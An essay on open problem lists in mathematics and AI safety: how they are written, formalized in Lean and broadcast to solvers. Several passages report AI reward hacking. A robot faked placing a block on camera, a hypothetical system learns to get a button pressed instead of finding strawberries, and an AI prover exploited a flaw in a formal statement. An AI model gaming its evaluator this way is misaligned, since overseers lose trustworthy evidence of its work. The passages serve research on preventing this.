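# Open problem lists and how they direct research

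## What an open problem list is and what it is meant to change

An open problem list is a published set of unsolved questions for other people to work on. The best-known examples in mathematics are the 23 problems David Hilbert presented in 1900 and the seven Millennium Prize Problems the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, and these are also the best-known lists in any field. Ecologists, physicians, geneticists and chemists have also written lists, and writers on AI safety have proposed them since 2011. People who know what is unsolved write these lists in the hope of changing what others work on.

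An entry is one problem on a list, with any explanation that comes with it. The list-writer is the person or group that selects, words and publishes the problems. A solver is any person or AI system that works on one. Solvers need context, which means knowing why a problem matters, what others have tried and what would count as a solution. Uptake is the work solvers do on a problem after it appears on a list.

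### Agendas, benchmarks, contests and calls

A research agenda sets out what its author or group thinks should happen next, usually with an argument that ties the parts together. A reader can take one entry from a problem list and ignore the rest, which is harder with an agenda. Hilbert's list is partly an agenda, because its 23rd problem calls for further development of the calculus of variations, the branch of mathematics that looks for the curve or function that makes some quantity as small or as large as possible. The historian Ivor Grattan-Guinness, in *A Sideways Look at Hilbert's Twenty-three Problems of 1900*, wondered why Hilbert did not then urge the same for every branch, and thought he had not considered carefully what a problem is. This criticism is a little harsh, since Hilbert (1900), in *Mathematical Problems*, introduced the 23rd as a general problem after a run of others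 that he had tried to keep definite.

An open problem list consists of questions nobody has answered, whereas a benchmark's author normally knows the answers and wants to measure the solver. The same question can still both measure solvers and advance research. Hilbert recalled that Johann Bernoulli posed the problem of the curve of quickest descent to the mathematicians of his day as a test of their methods, and that the calculus of variations grew out of it and similar problems. Anyone who runs an AI system on a list of unsolved problems and counts the successes is likewise using the list as a benchmark.

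The organiser of a prize contest adds a reward, a judge and rules to a problem. Clay's seven problems are both a list and a contest, with a million dollars on each. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, stand for at least two years after that, and win general acceptance among mathematicians before the institute considers paying. A funder who issues a call, by contrast, pays for a proposal before anyone has done the work. Helbing (2012), in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery by Formulating Grand Scientific Challenges*, wanted to combine these approaches. He took Hilbert as his model, grouped questions about society and the economy under fourteen headings, and planned a platform on which sponsors would put money behind a question and pay for the best solutions instead of the best proposals. One of his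 entries is how to promote security and peace. He conceded that stating the problems more precisely was part of the scientific work, so an outsider who takes up such an entry starts with a topic and still has to define the problem.

In practice, people list all of these together. Michael Aird's directory of question collections for the effective altruism community, last updated in December 2022, includes research agendas, student project ideas, and questions that a funder, Open Philanthropy, thought might affect its grants. Aird warned readers that some of the questions might no longer be open. Mixing these kinds of list does little harm to readers who want something to investigate, but it matters to anyone judging what lists achieve, because a group that publishes an agenda would probably have done much of the work on it anyway.

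### The main kinds of list

Hilbert's is the standard example of a list by one author. He spoke in Paris on 8 August 1900, at the Second International Congress of Mathematicians, and had time for only ten of the 23 problems; the Göttingen Academy of Sciences published the rest soon afterwards. He said a good problem should be clear and easy to grasp, and hard enough to entice people but not so inaccessible that their efforts are futile. A list by one author reflects that author's point of view and blind spots. According to Grattan-Guinness, Hilbert covered his own specialities, number theory and algebra, impressively, but covered applied mathematics poorly. He also largely missed the achievements of the Italian geometers, apparently because he had trouble reading Italian. The list leaves out Fermat's Last Theorem and the three-body problem, though Hilbert used both as model problems in his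 opening remarks.

One-author lists can also be modest. Alessandrini's *A Small Collection of Open Problems* (2020) gathers problems that had puzzled him over the years, most of which other people had stated first, and promises solvers grappa, wine or Havana cigars.

He took the idea of prizes from the Scottish Book. In 1935 Stefan Banach bought a large notebook for the mathematicians who met almost daily in the cafés of Lwów, then in Poland. He left it with the headwaiter of the Scottish Coffee House, who brought it out on request. Stanisław Ulam, a member of the group, described the practice in a preface that the history archive MacTutor reproduces in *The Scottish Book*. The members usually discussed a problem at length before writing it down, but a few entries still turned out to be trivial, and the group solved several on the spot or soon after. The last date in the book is 31 May 1941.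 Mauldin, in *Some problems from the Scottish Book*, counts 193 problems, a few of them central to later mathematics and others still unsolved when he wrote. In 1936 Stanisław Mazur offered a live goose for solving problem 153, and according to MacTutor's *6th November* he presented one to Per Enflo, who had solved the problem in 1972.

A workshop list comes out of a single meeting. At workshops hosted by the American Institute of Mathematics (AIM), participants draw up the list on the first Monday afternoon. AIM's *The Importance of a Problem List* (2026) describes a moderated session of about three hours in which they formulate between eight and 48 problems while a scribe writes down careful versions. Some lists keep growing after the workshop. *Moments of L-functions Problem List* (Hamieh, Kadiri and colleagues, 2024) began at a five-day meeting in British Columbia in July 2022 and includes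 problems added from later meetings.

Editors of a community list collect problems from a whole field over many years. Examples include the Kourovka Notebook in group theory and the Kirby lists in low-dimensional topology. The Association for Mathematical Research's *Problem Lists* dates the Notebook's 18th edition to 2014.

A tracker is a list that someone keeps up to date with the status of each problem, and often with who is working on it. AIM built software for annotated lists like this because write-ups of workshop sessions go out of date quickly. Each problem gets a permanent number and web address, nobody changes its statement except to correct typos, and experts curate the remarks underneath. A similar website covers the problems of Paul Erdős.

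### How researchers choose problems without a list

Researchers had problems to work on long before anyone published lists of them, so a list competes with other influences on what they choose. One is training. Hilbert thought mathematicians neglected the calculus of variations partly because they lacked reliable modern textbooks. Supervisors, senior colleagues and luck also influence the choice. Hilbert reported that Karl Weierstrass felt fortunate to have met an important problem at the very start of his career. Alessandrini's colleague Gene Fabes gave him a stronger form of the first problem in his collection in 1981, and Alessandrini was still offering the problem to younger mathematicians 39 years later.

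Fashion also influences which problems get attention. Georg Cantor's theory of sets was just winning general acceptance in 1900, and Hilbert put a problem from it first on his list. Funding has a similar effect where researchers must persuade a panel before starting, since a panel presumably finds it easier to back a question it already recognises.

The last influence is private knowledge of what is unsolved. In Lwów a mathematician could learn this by sitting at the right café table. It was harder elsewhere. Helbing complained that conventional journals rarely publish open questions, so much of this knowledge is left to conversation. Even experts in the same room can disagree about what is unsolved. After Hilbert's lecture, Giuseppe Peano remarked that his colleagues had essentially solved the second problem, on the consistency of arithmetic.

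An open problem list affects some of these influences more than others. It can replace private knowledge fairly directly, because an outsider can read in an hour what insiders picked up over years. It may shift fashion if enough people admire the person who wrote it. By itself, it does very little to make up for a missing textbook or persuade an unwilling funder.

### From writing to recording

For a list to change anything, someone must write a problem down, and a person able to work on it must read the entry, choose it over other work, and work on it until they solve it or give up. Someone must then record the outcome where the next reader will find it. If any of these steps fails, the list fails for that entry.

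Hilbert's list and the Scottish Book illustrate most of the failures. An entry may be a topic rather than a problem, as Hilbert's 23rd is. An entry may also never reach its readers. The reviewer for the *Jahrbuch*, the reviewing journal of the time, left out Hilbert's fifth, eleventh and fourteenth problems, so anyone who relied on the review learned of only twenty. The Scottish Book hardly reached anyone outside Lwów until Ulam circulated a translation in the late 1950s. He kept the original wording and did not explain terms that everyone in Lwów had understood but that others might no longer use. A capable reader may also choose not to work on the problems. According to Grattan-Guinness, Henri Poincaré, Hilbert's French contemporary, never explicitly tackled any of Hilbert's problems in the twelve years before his death, and he did not mention any in his own 1908 survey of the future of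 mathematics.

Recording the outcome of work on a problem is easy to forget because it comes after the interesting part. Ulam knew that others had solved many of the Scottish problems, but he judged that following the literature in so many fields would take him too long, so he asked recipients of the list to send him news of solutions. Abandoned attempts are worth recording too, since otherwise someone else may spend a year reaching the same dead end.

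A recent case shows how the official record can lag behind a result. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that is part of Hilbert's eighth problem and one of Clay's seven. He had found the proof with the company's AI model, Claude, and it runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library declared full confidence in the proof a day later. No human can read all of it, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* calls the machine check as close to a confirmation as anyone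 can offer for now. On 22 November Clay's website still marked the problem as unsolved, according to unwire.hk. That listing was correct under the prize rules, but it would have misled a reader who consulted nothing else.

Each link depends on the one before it, so their success rates multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the six links holds for 70 per cent of the entries that reach it. About 12 of 100 problems would then reach the end (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.118). If one link holds for only 10 per cent, no more than 10 problems get through, even if the other five links are perfect. A list-writer should therefore look for the weakest link first, since better wording does little if the right people never see the list.

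### Counterfactual effect

Suppose now that every link holds and the entries are falling one after another. This still does not establish that the list did anything, because people might have solved the same problems without it. The counterfactual effect of a list is the difference between what researchers did with the list and what they would have done without it. It has three terms:

effect = W − A − G

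W is the value of the work solvers do on the listed problems. A is the value of the work those problems would have received without the list. G is the value of what solvers would otherwise have done with the time the list drew away. A solver who would have worked on a listed problem anyway adds equally to W and A, and nothing to G.

The two lists below are invented, and each solution counts for 10 points.

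| | List 1 | List 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 20 | 20 |
| Entries solved | 12 | 3 |
| W: value of the work | 120 | 30 |
| A: value that would have come anyway | 100 | 0 |
| G: value of what solvers gave up | 15 | 12 |
| Counterfactual effect | 5 | 18 |

Solvers settled 12 of the 20 entries on the first list, but the list's net gain was only half a solution. They would have settled ten of those entries without it, and for the other two they gave up work worth 15 points. The second list has only three solved entries but did more than three times as much good. If the solvers drawn in by the first list had given up 25 points of other work, that list would have done harm. The same calculation applies when a list only speeds up a solution. If the solution comes five years sooner, the gain is the value of having it for those five years.

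A count of solved entries can also understate a list's value. An entry that nobody has solved may still have been a very good one to list, because W includes what people find while trying to solve it. Ernst Kummer did not prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but the attempt led him to ideal numbers, and Hilbert placed a generalised form of these at the centre of the number theory of his day.

Real cases rarely allow such clean subtraction. Hilbert's third problem was to prove that two tetrahedra with equal bases and heights, and therefore equal volumes, cannot always be cut up and reassembled into one another. According to a note to the English translation, Max Dehn proved this after Hilbert wrote the text, and Dehn's first paper appeared in the same 1900 volume of the Göttingen journal as the list. On a simple count, the list succeeded within months. But Dehn was Hilbert's doctoral student and could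 have heard the problem from him in conversation, so the published list may have contributed nothing. The list's effect is also doubtful for the Riemann hypothesis, which was 41 years old when Hilbert listed it and already famous when Clay did. A is likely to be largest for old, famous problems like this one.

Nobody can directly observe how research would have gone without a list. A rough check is to look at comparable questions that no one listed. According to Grattan-Guinness, Hilbert posed no problems in matrix theory, mathematical statistics or mathematical logic. All three still grew from the 1920s onwards, and they later helped to solve several of the problems he did list. This is weak evidence because it leaves out unlisted branches that declined, but it is a reason not to credit a list with everything that came after it.

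Grattan-Guinness suspected that the glamour of Hilbert's selection of problems had somewhat distorted priorities in twentieth-century mathematics. He did not try to measure the loss, which would have required estimating the value of research that nobody carried out.

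## Writing a problem so that an outsider can work on it

People who write entries for strangers may leave terms unexplained, as Ulam did with the Scottish Book, because it is hard to notice what they know that the reader doesn't. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend), has described four functions of publishing a problem: defining it, giving context, giving newcomers somewhere to start, and making its importance and difficulty publicly known. The first three depend on how the list-writer words the entry, while the last mainly concerns the standing that a solver can expect to gain.

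Wentworth considers a problem well defined if anyone who understands the explanation should be able to recognise a solution. To test this, he imagines asking 50 researchers whether a proposed answer solves the problem, and considers whether they would agree. He applied the test to embedded agency, the question of how an agent can reason about a world that it is part of, and thought the researchers would probably disagree. Hilbert's problem about the two tetrahedra passes the test easily, while Helbing's entry on how to promote peace does not.

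Wentworth tied a problem's context closely to its definition. A list-writer chooses a particular wording because an answer to it would be useful, and a solver who does not know the reason may end up working on a similar question whose answer is useless.

An important problem may lack a starting point, meaning an existing technique and an explanation of why it falls short. One reader of an early proposal to list AI safety problems could not see how anybody would begin working on getting a future AI system to recognise humans as special, because nobody knew how such a system would be built.

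A problem's description must also report existing work accurately. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, in their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), explain that "open" on the Erdős website roughly means that at least one professional mathematician looked for a published solution and didn't find one. The site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open at the end of October 2025. Mathematicians had already wasted effort on Erdős problems that others had solved. One solution was published in 1976 as "On a problem of P. Erdős", a title that doesn't identify the problem and so is little help in a search.

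### The cost of context

LessWrong, a discussion site where many people write about AI alignment, built a feature called Open Questions. Its developers hoped that full-time researchers at organisations such as Open Philanthropy and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would post questions from their own work, and that willing readers would spend days, weeks or months answering them. The researchers did not hand over their work this way. Ruby, one of the developers, blamed much of this on the effort needed to convey context. At best, the person asking had to explain a large part of a current project, and at worst, the person answering needed months or years of study. Researchers he interviewed repeatedly raised this difficulty.

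That is a developer's diagnosis, and he had no comparison between questions posted with full context and the same questions posted without it. But simple arithmetic makes it plausible. Let C be the hours it takes to explain the background, n the number of questions that share this background, q the hours needed to write up each question, p the chance of a usable answer, and t the hours the researcher would otherwise have spent finding that answer. Posting saves the researcher time only if

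p × t > C/n + q

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher needs 20 hours to explain the background and one hour to write each question, and that a quarter of the questions get an answer that saves 30 hours of work. Each question then saves 7.5 hours on average. A researcher with only one question would spend 21 hours writing it up and would do better to work alone. With ten questions on the same background, the writing takes three hours per question, so posting them is worthwhile.

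Ruby's alternative reduces the work of learning the background in a similar way. He proposed research agendas, each owned by a very small number of people committed to working on it. An agenda would combine a set of open questions with a method for answering them, and its owners would write down enough of the background for others to study it and perhaps join in. In a question-and-answer forum, by contrast, many people each give a problem a little attention, and nobody may give it enough to learn the background.

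Wentworth thought that someone with good problems, writing skill and a large enough audience might create a research field from nothing. Ruby replied that this made it sound too easy. He cited the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who used "paradigm" to mean an achievement striking enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do. On this view, people abandon their current work because of an achievement, and rarely because of a list of questions alone. Another participant partly agreed, saying that the problems are only preparation and that a paradigm forms when someone solves them with new concepts that others can reuse.

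If Ruby is right, lists should work best in fields where the achievement already exists. Hilbert could leave out most of the context because his readers had learned it from the same textbooks. Someone writing a list in a young field has to supply that context, and readers may not accept it.

### Cutting a large problem into parts

The question of how to make advanced AI safe is too large for anyone to take on in an afternoon, or even in a doctorate. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) began with a deliberately silly version, which was to design an AI system that people can safely ask to paint every car on Earth pink. The system must not paint everything else pink to make sure it misses no cars, and it must not run anyone over. He divided this into smaller problems. One is to find a measure of impact that would let the system avoid large side effects. Another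 is to make the system notice when its training examples fit more than one concept. For example, if every photograph of a hidden tank was taken on a sunny day and every photograph of an empty forest on a cloudy one, the system may learn to recognise sunshine instead of tanks.

Yudkowsky also suggested three ways to start on any of the parts. A solver could look for the problem in existing machine-learning systems, or build a toy model in the hope of finding something experts had not predicted. A mathematician could analyse an idealised agent with unlimited computing power, provided the assumptions were exact enough for others to check the conclusions.

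Splitting off part of a problem assumes something about how the whole problem will be solved. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected to this split in the comments. He preferred to turn nearly all the parts into a single learning problem, for example by having people reject plans with huge side effects so that the system learns to avoid them, and only then ask which things were especially hard to learn. Yudkowsky did not expect learning to solve these problems so easily. If Christiano was right, an outsider could spend a year on a measure of impact that nobody would need. A list-writer should therefore state the assumption that makes a part worth solving, so that a solver who rejects it can work on something else.

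Mathematicians can sometimes prove that solving the parts of a problem would solve the whole, which gives anyone interested in the whole good reason to attempt the parts. More often, the smaller problem is only a special case of the larger one. A Hadamard matrix, for example, is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places, and mathematicians conjecture that one exists for every size divisible by four. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of problems maintained by Google DeepMind, gives 668 as the smallest unresolved size. Finding a grid of that size would settle that case and possibly nothing else. The collection's policy is to list the simplest open version of a conjecture beside the general one, which lets newcomers attempt a smaller problem while still seeing the larger one.

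Solvers can also finish one part of a problem without helping to solve the rest. In the discussion of Wentworth's four functions, one commenter gave the example of logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. The commenter thought it had fully solved an important open problem, but that the solution did not seem to be one that others could build on. This was one person's impression, and mathematicians have found uses for results long after publication. But a list that only records which problems are solved would not show the difference between logical induction and a result that opened up the field.

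The other mistake is to choose parts because they are easy to state. People call this the streetlight effect, after the joke about a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. Wentworth worried about a version of it in which problems that are easy to explain reach more people than valuable problems that are hard to explain.

Some lists for AI systems openly select for convenience. *OEIS Open* (2026) uses conjectures that another team drew from an encyclopedia of integer sequences. That team had an AI model pick 500 out of 2,649, partly because they looked like good candidates for automated proof. Such conjectures are also fairly safe to translate into computer-readable form, because they generally involve only whole numbers and elementary operations. Selecting them this way suits a benchmark but is a much weaker guide to what mathematicians should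 work on. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe the 492 conjectures that remained after exclusions as of uncertain mathematical significance.

*Formal Conjectures* leans the same way. Of its 7,559 statements, 4,689 are labelled as number theory and only 180 as algebraic geometry. Contributors can state a problem only in terms that Lean's mathematical library defines or that they define themselves. But 3,424 of the statements come from Erdős's problems, and he favoured number theory and combinatorics, so the ease of stating problems in Lean explains only some of the imbalance.

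### Letting a computer judge the answer

First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems, has used a real panel similar to the 50 researchers Wentworth imagines. In its second round, 30 expert referees reviewed 39 submitted proofs, with two or three referees for each. They could consider novelty and exposition, and could ask for revisions instead of rejecting a flawed proof. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that such judgements are subjective and that people have to repeat the review for every new AI system.

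The writer of a problem list can avoid the need for referees by asking for an object that a program can check, such as a graph with some rare property. Most open problems do not ask for an object, however, and if the requested object does not exist, a solver can search for it forever. *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a list of this kind, estimates that 10 to 40 per cent of its entries have no solution of the required form.

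Stating a problem in Lean or a similar formal language removes the most human judgement, because a program can then check any proof. Adamczewski and Bloom stated 68 conjectures this way and accepted a proof of either the conjecture or its negation, so a false conjecture could still be resolved. Questions that ask for a value must first be reworded as conjectures. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is five, six or seven, so Adamczewski and Bloom wrote a separate conjecture for each.

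Requiring this precision can exclude some problems and some useful results. In a workshop list that the American Institute of Mathematics has published in Lean, notes mark problems 12 and 13, which both call for a fast method, as not formalized. Problem 12 is about factoring whole numbers and states what speed would count as progress, but a formal version would also have to define what a method is and how to count its steps. *FrontierMath Erdős* gives no credit for showing that a conjecture implies a famous unsolved problem, though mathematicians would often regard that as the definitive result on the conjecture.

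Formal checking by computer also can't show whether a result is worth having. Myers and Asher (2026) discussed a batch of AI solutions to Erdős problems. Human graders had found 137 of them fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Joseph Myers thought formal checking could help separate the two groups, but would help much less in deciding whether the correct solutions had proved anything interesting.

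### When the formal text is not what the author meant

Erdős problem 480 concerns an endless sequence of numbers x₁, x₂, … between 0 and 1. It asks whether there must be infinitely many pairs m and n for which

|xₘ₊ₙ − xₙ| ≤ 1/(√5 n)

The question is whether the sequence must keep returning very close to values it has already taken. Fan Chung and Ronald Graham proved that it must. Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, later produced a proof too, but according to the mathematician John Baez, that proof was trivial and exploited an error in the formal statement.

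The formal statement in Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 480* requires m to be nonzero, a condition missing from the English wording. Human readers assume it without thinking, but Lean's natural numbers include zero. If m could be zero, the left-hand side would be xₙ − xₙ, which is zero for every n, so infinitely many pairs would satisfy the inequality for any sequence. An omission like this would be enough to explain the trivial proof, though an error elsewhere in the statement could also explain it. Every step of such a proof is valid, so 50 Lean experts would all agree that it proves the formal statement. Wentworth's test therefore works only if the experts also know what Erdős wanted to find out.

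*Formal Conjectures* has fixed 291 errors of this general kind. In 252 of them (87 per cent), the English text was clear and the translator made a mistake, such as dropping a condition or misplacing a bracket. Another 23 came from conventions that specialists leave unstated. For example, one of Ben Green's problems about sets of whole numbers up to N is meant only for large N, although this is not stated, and the first formal version required the result for every N from 1 upwards. In the remaining 16, the English source was wrong. These counts cover only errors that somebody noticed, and errors in the source are probably the hardest for a Lean expert from another field to notice.

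An audit of 100 statements from the collection found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Seven differed slightly but were no easier, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. Only the last three could have let a solver get credit for proving too little. But the audited statements had known answers. Nobody has a full proof of an open problem to compare with its statement, so some errors may remain until someone solves it.

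Corrections found while formalizing a problem can improve its original statement. Erdős problem 978 asked whether a polynomial f of degree k takes infinitely many values not divisible by the (k−2)th power of any prime. People who tried to formalize it found that it needed several extra conditions, including that k is greater than 3 and not a power of two. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős website, regularly rewords problems after reports like this.

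The website's statement of Problem 728 was vague. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), a first AI solution settled one reading of the problem, but nobody could tell whether Erdős had meant that reading. A second AI solution followed, and the problem now counts as fully solved. When Kevin Buzzard heard about an AI proof of Problem 124, he first asked for someone who cared about Erdős problems to confirm the statement (Nguyễn and Buzzard, 2025, *Erdos 124 AI Solution*). The statement did contain an unintended extra assumption, but Aristotle's proof had not used it.

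A formal statement may also be a poor version of the question even when the translation contains no errors. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), another collection of open problems, dropped Vaught's conjecture, a well-known conjecture in logic, because the available formal version followed trivially from the continuum hypothesis (the claim that no infinite size lies between those of the whole numbers and the real numbers).

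List-writers can catch many of these errors early by proving easy consequences of their own definitions. More than a third of the statements in *Formal Conjectures* serve this purpose. Its maintainers also regularly run AI provers on the open problems, and when they inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs, they mostly find faulty statements. If a prover settles an open problem in seconds, the problem's statement is worth rechecking.

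It helps if someone other than the solver writes the statement in advance. OpenAI used such a statement when it announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force, which would establish two of the four alternatives in Clay's official problem. It took the formal statement almost unchanged from *Formal Conjectures*, so it could not have shaped the statement to fit its proof. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) still reports a dispute over whether the formal statement matches the informal one, and adds that the proof does not address the version of the problem without an outside force.

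### A worked entry

Outside mathematics, the writer of a problem list usually cannot state a problem formally, but can still make a vague question specific enough that an outsider could attempt it. One such question is how to make an AI system care about what people point at rather than about their approval. Yudkowsky imagined one person holding objects up to a camera while another presses a button whenever the object is a strawberry. A system trained on this might learn to find strawberries or to get the button pressed, and both goals fit the training equally well.

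Christiano gave a real example he had heard from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. A robot that was supposed to put a block in a slot instead held the block so that it appeared on camera to be in the slot, though it was far away. The entry below is invented but builds on both.

| Field | Text |
|---|---|
| Statement | A simulated robot learns to put strawberries in a bowl. Its only feedback is a score from a program that watches through one camera. In training the camera is never wrong. Find a training method after which the robot still delivers real strawberries once it could also earn the score by fooling the camera. The method may use a diagram of what causes what in the simulation. It may not use extra sensors or examples of a fooled camera. |
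| Reason | People may have to judge the work of future AI systems through screens and reports. A system trained on those judgements could learn to produce work that only looks good. |
| Known attempts | In the block-and-slot case, Christiano believed the engineers solved the problem by giving the robot the positions of its joints. Yudkowsky suggested tying the goal directly to the object in front of the camera, so that no route through the person pressing the button would count. |
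| First step | Train an ordinary robot in the simulation, put a photograph of a strawberry within reach, and check that the robot holds it up to the camera. If it does not, report that and stop. |
| Required skills | Training simulated robots by trial and error, and reading simple cause-and-effect diagrams. No background in AI alignment. |
| Test of success | The list-writer keeps back 1,000 scenes with three kinds of trick that the solver has not seen. Over five separate training runs, the robot must deliver a real strawberry in at least 95 per cent of the scenes. An ordinary robot must fail in at least half of them. The solver must state what the method assumes. |

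The ban on extra sensors, like the condition on m in problem 480, rules out an easy answer that would satisfy the wording without teaching anyone anything new. The last requirement is there because the training data alone cannot distinguish between the two goals. Any method that succeeds must therefore assume something about which goal to prefer, and that assumption is the part a later researcher would want to reuse.

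Although the 95 per cent threshold is arbitrary, 50 researchers would agree on whether a robot had reached it, but not that reaching it answers the original question. The entry is one part of a larger problem, and its value depends on whether the method also works when nobody can draw the diagram of causes. A careful list-writer would list that harder version too, and search the decade of research since Yudkowsky's article before calling either version open.

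Writing all this takes far longer than asking the vague question, and most of the time goes into building the simulation and the hidden scenes, which the list-writer can reuse for a dozen related entries. The row on skills takes almost no time to write, yet a robotics student who has never read about alignment can learn from it that they could work on the problem. Neel Nanda graded his 200 problems about the inner workings of neural networks by difficulty for similar reasons.

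## Reaching people with the right skills

The list-writer doesn't know which robotics student could solve the strawberry problem and so can't write to that student directly; the student has to come across the problem. Broadcast search means announcing a problem to many people, because nobody knows in advance who can solve it, and letting them decide whether to try.

In 1714, the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a practical way to find a ship's longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, who advised the board that judged the entries, insisted that only astronomy could provide the answer. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) recounts that the practical solution was a clock by John Harrison, an unknown carpenter and clockmaker from Yorkshire. If the board had written only to people Newton recommended, it would presumably have reached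 astronomers and not Harrison.

If each of n readers has the same chance p of solving a problem, and the readers succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here 1 − p is the chance that one reader fails, and (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all n fail. If three insiders each have a 20 per cent chance of solving the problem, the chance that at least one does is about 49 per cent (1 − 0.8³). If five hundred outsiders each have a 0.2 per cent chance, it is about 63 per cent (1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰). The outsiders as a group are more likely to solve the problem, even though each is a hundred times less likely to do so than an insider.

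That advantage is easily lost, because n counts only the people who try. If one reader in ten starts work, n falls to 50 and the chance falls to about 10 per cent. About 335 outsiders would have to work on the problem to match the three insiders. The loss may be smaller, since people who already have an idea are more likely to start.

Readers may also share gaps in their knowledge. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the problem needs a technique nobody in the group has learned, and that otherwise each reader's chance of solving it is doubled, so that the average stays the same.

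| | Three insiders | 500 readers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone tries, independently | 49% | 63% |
| One outside reader in ten tries | 49% | 10% |
| Even chance that the whole group lacks a needed technique | 39% | 43% |

In the last row, adding more readers of the same kind could not raise the chance above 50 per cent, however many were added. A list-writer who has already reached 500 chemists will therefore often gain more by reaching 50 physicists than by reaching another 500 chemists.

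### What happened at InnoCentive

InnoCentive, a company that grew out of the drug maker Eli Lilly in 2001, runs broadcast searches for other firms. Jeppesen and Lakhani studied 166 problems from the laboratories of 26 firms. The firms' own scientists had failed to solve most of them, in some cases after several years. InnoCentive's staff helped the firms turn each problem into a statement of two or three pages, with a deadline, criteria for judging solutions and a prize, which averaged about $30,000. The company announced new problems in weekly emails to its registered users, who eventually numbered over 80,000. The firms judged the submissions without knowing who had written them.

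The firms accepted solutions to 49 of the 166 problems, or 29.5 per cent. On average, 241 people opened each problem's full statement and ten submitted a solution.

These figures allow a rough check of the formula. The 166 problems drew about 40,000 openings and 75 winning submissions, or 0.19 per cent of openings, which is almost the same as the value of p for the 500 readers above. With 241 independent readers per problem, the formula predicts that 36 per cent of the problems would be solved. The true figure was lower because the wins were concentrated in fewer problems. Of the solved problems, 29 per cent had between two and five winners, while 117 problems had no winner. Readership also varied, from 19 people for one problem to 1,058 for another.

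The study's most relevant finding here is that solvers were more likely to win the further a problem lay from their own field. Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed all 993 people who had submitted solutions and used 320 replies, 39 of them from winners. Each person rated the problem from 1 (inside their field of expertise) through 4 (at its boundary) to 7 (outside it). The analysis adjusted for how familiar the problem was, how long the person had worked on it and what kinds of people chose to submit. Each additional point on the scale went with a 3.3 per cent increase in the odds of winning (standard error 1.7). The paper uses the word "odds", but the estimate looks more like 3.3 percentage points of probability.

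This is weak evidence for a popular idea. The effect was only just statistically significant, and it was no longer significant (p = 0.11) when Jeppesen and Lakhani left out solvers who had worked in teams. The average rating was 2.9, so the typical submitter placed the problem inside or near their own field. The study is therefore better evidence about people near the edge of a field than about complete strangers to it. Jeppesen and Lakhani thought the benefit of distance might reverse further out, where people would rule themselves out and never submit.

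The choice of problems also favoured outsiders. One firm posted a problem only because the specialists it consulted could not explain a pathology seen in its research. A protein crystallographer solved it with methods common in her own field. But specialists might well do better than the crystallographer on a problem that nobody in their field has seriously tried.

Jeppesen and Lakhani reported a larger effect for women, whom they treated as outsiders to the scientific establishment. In their model, being female raised a submitter's probability of winning by 23.4 per cent, but the survey included only seven female winners. Among all 993 submitters, nine of 113 women (8 per cent) and 50 of 880 men (6 per cent) won, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

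InnoCentive organised its list by tagging problems by discipline, and it asked users which disciplines interested them. A minor result of the study was that people whose interests matched a problem's main discipline were more likely to submit a solution, but the study found no sign that they were more likely to win.

### Problems that take months to understand

InnoCentive's solvers could work on a problem without first learning a new field. About two-thirds had doctorates. They spent an average of 43 hours on a submission, with winners averaging 112 hours and everyone else 33. Nearly three-quarters of the winners based their submission at least partly on a solution that they or someone else had already developed. So broadcast search often found someone who already had most of the answer and could recognise this from a few pages.

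This is much harder when a problem takes months of background reading. The 166 problems attracted about 1,640 submissions, or 34 for every problem solved. If each submitter had first needed 500 hours of reading, about three months of full-time work, the total would have been nearly 17,000 hours per solved problem. That is more than eight working years, mostly by people who did not win. They would have kept what they learned, but they would have given up a large amount of other work, which is G in the formula for counterfactual effect. Many would sensibly decline to start, which lowers n on the problems where p is already low.

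Having to do months of background reading also makes it harder for solvers to select themselves. A crystallographer can tell from a short problem statement whether her methods apply. If she has to read for three months to find out, the announcement gives her no reason to respond. Outsiders are also supposed to succeed because they do not share a field's assumptions, and they may well pick those up from three months of its literature.

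The effort of explaining and learning a problem's background therefore limits both who will publish an open problem and who can work on it. Hobbyists work on Erdős's problems, but many of those take only a minute to understand. For problems that need more background, a list-writer can look for a part that someone could attempt with skills they already have, or find a way to pay people for the time they spend reading.

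### Labels for beginners

Open-source software projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to change, regularly publish small problems. On GitHub, which hosts many of these projects, maintainers can mark a bug or request as a "good first issue" to show that it suits a newcomer. The label serves the same purpose as Nanda's difficulty grades, and maintainers have used it often enough for researchers to measure the outcomes.

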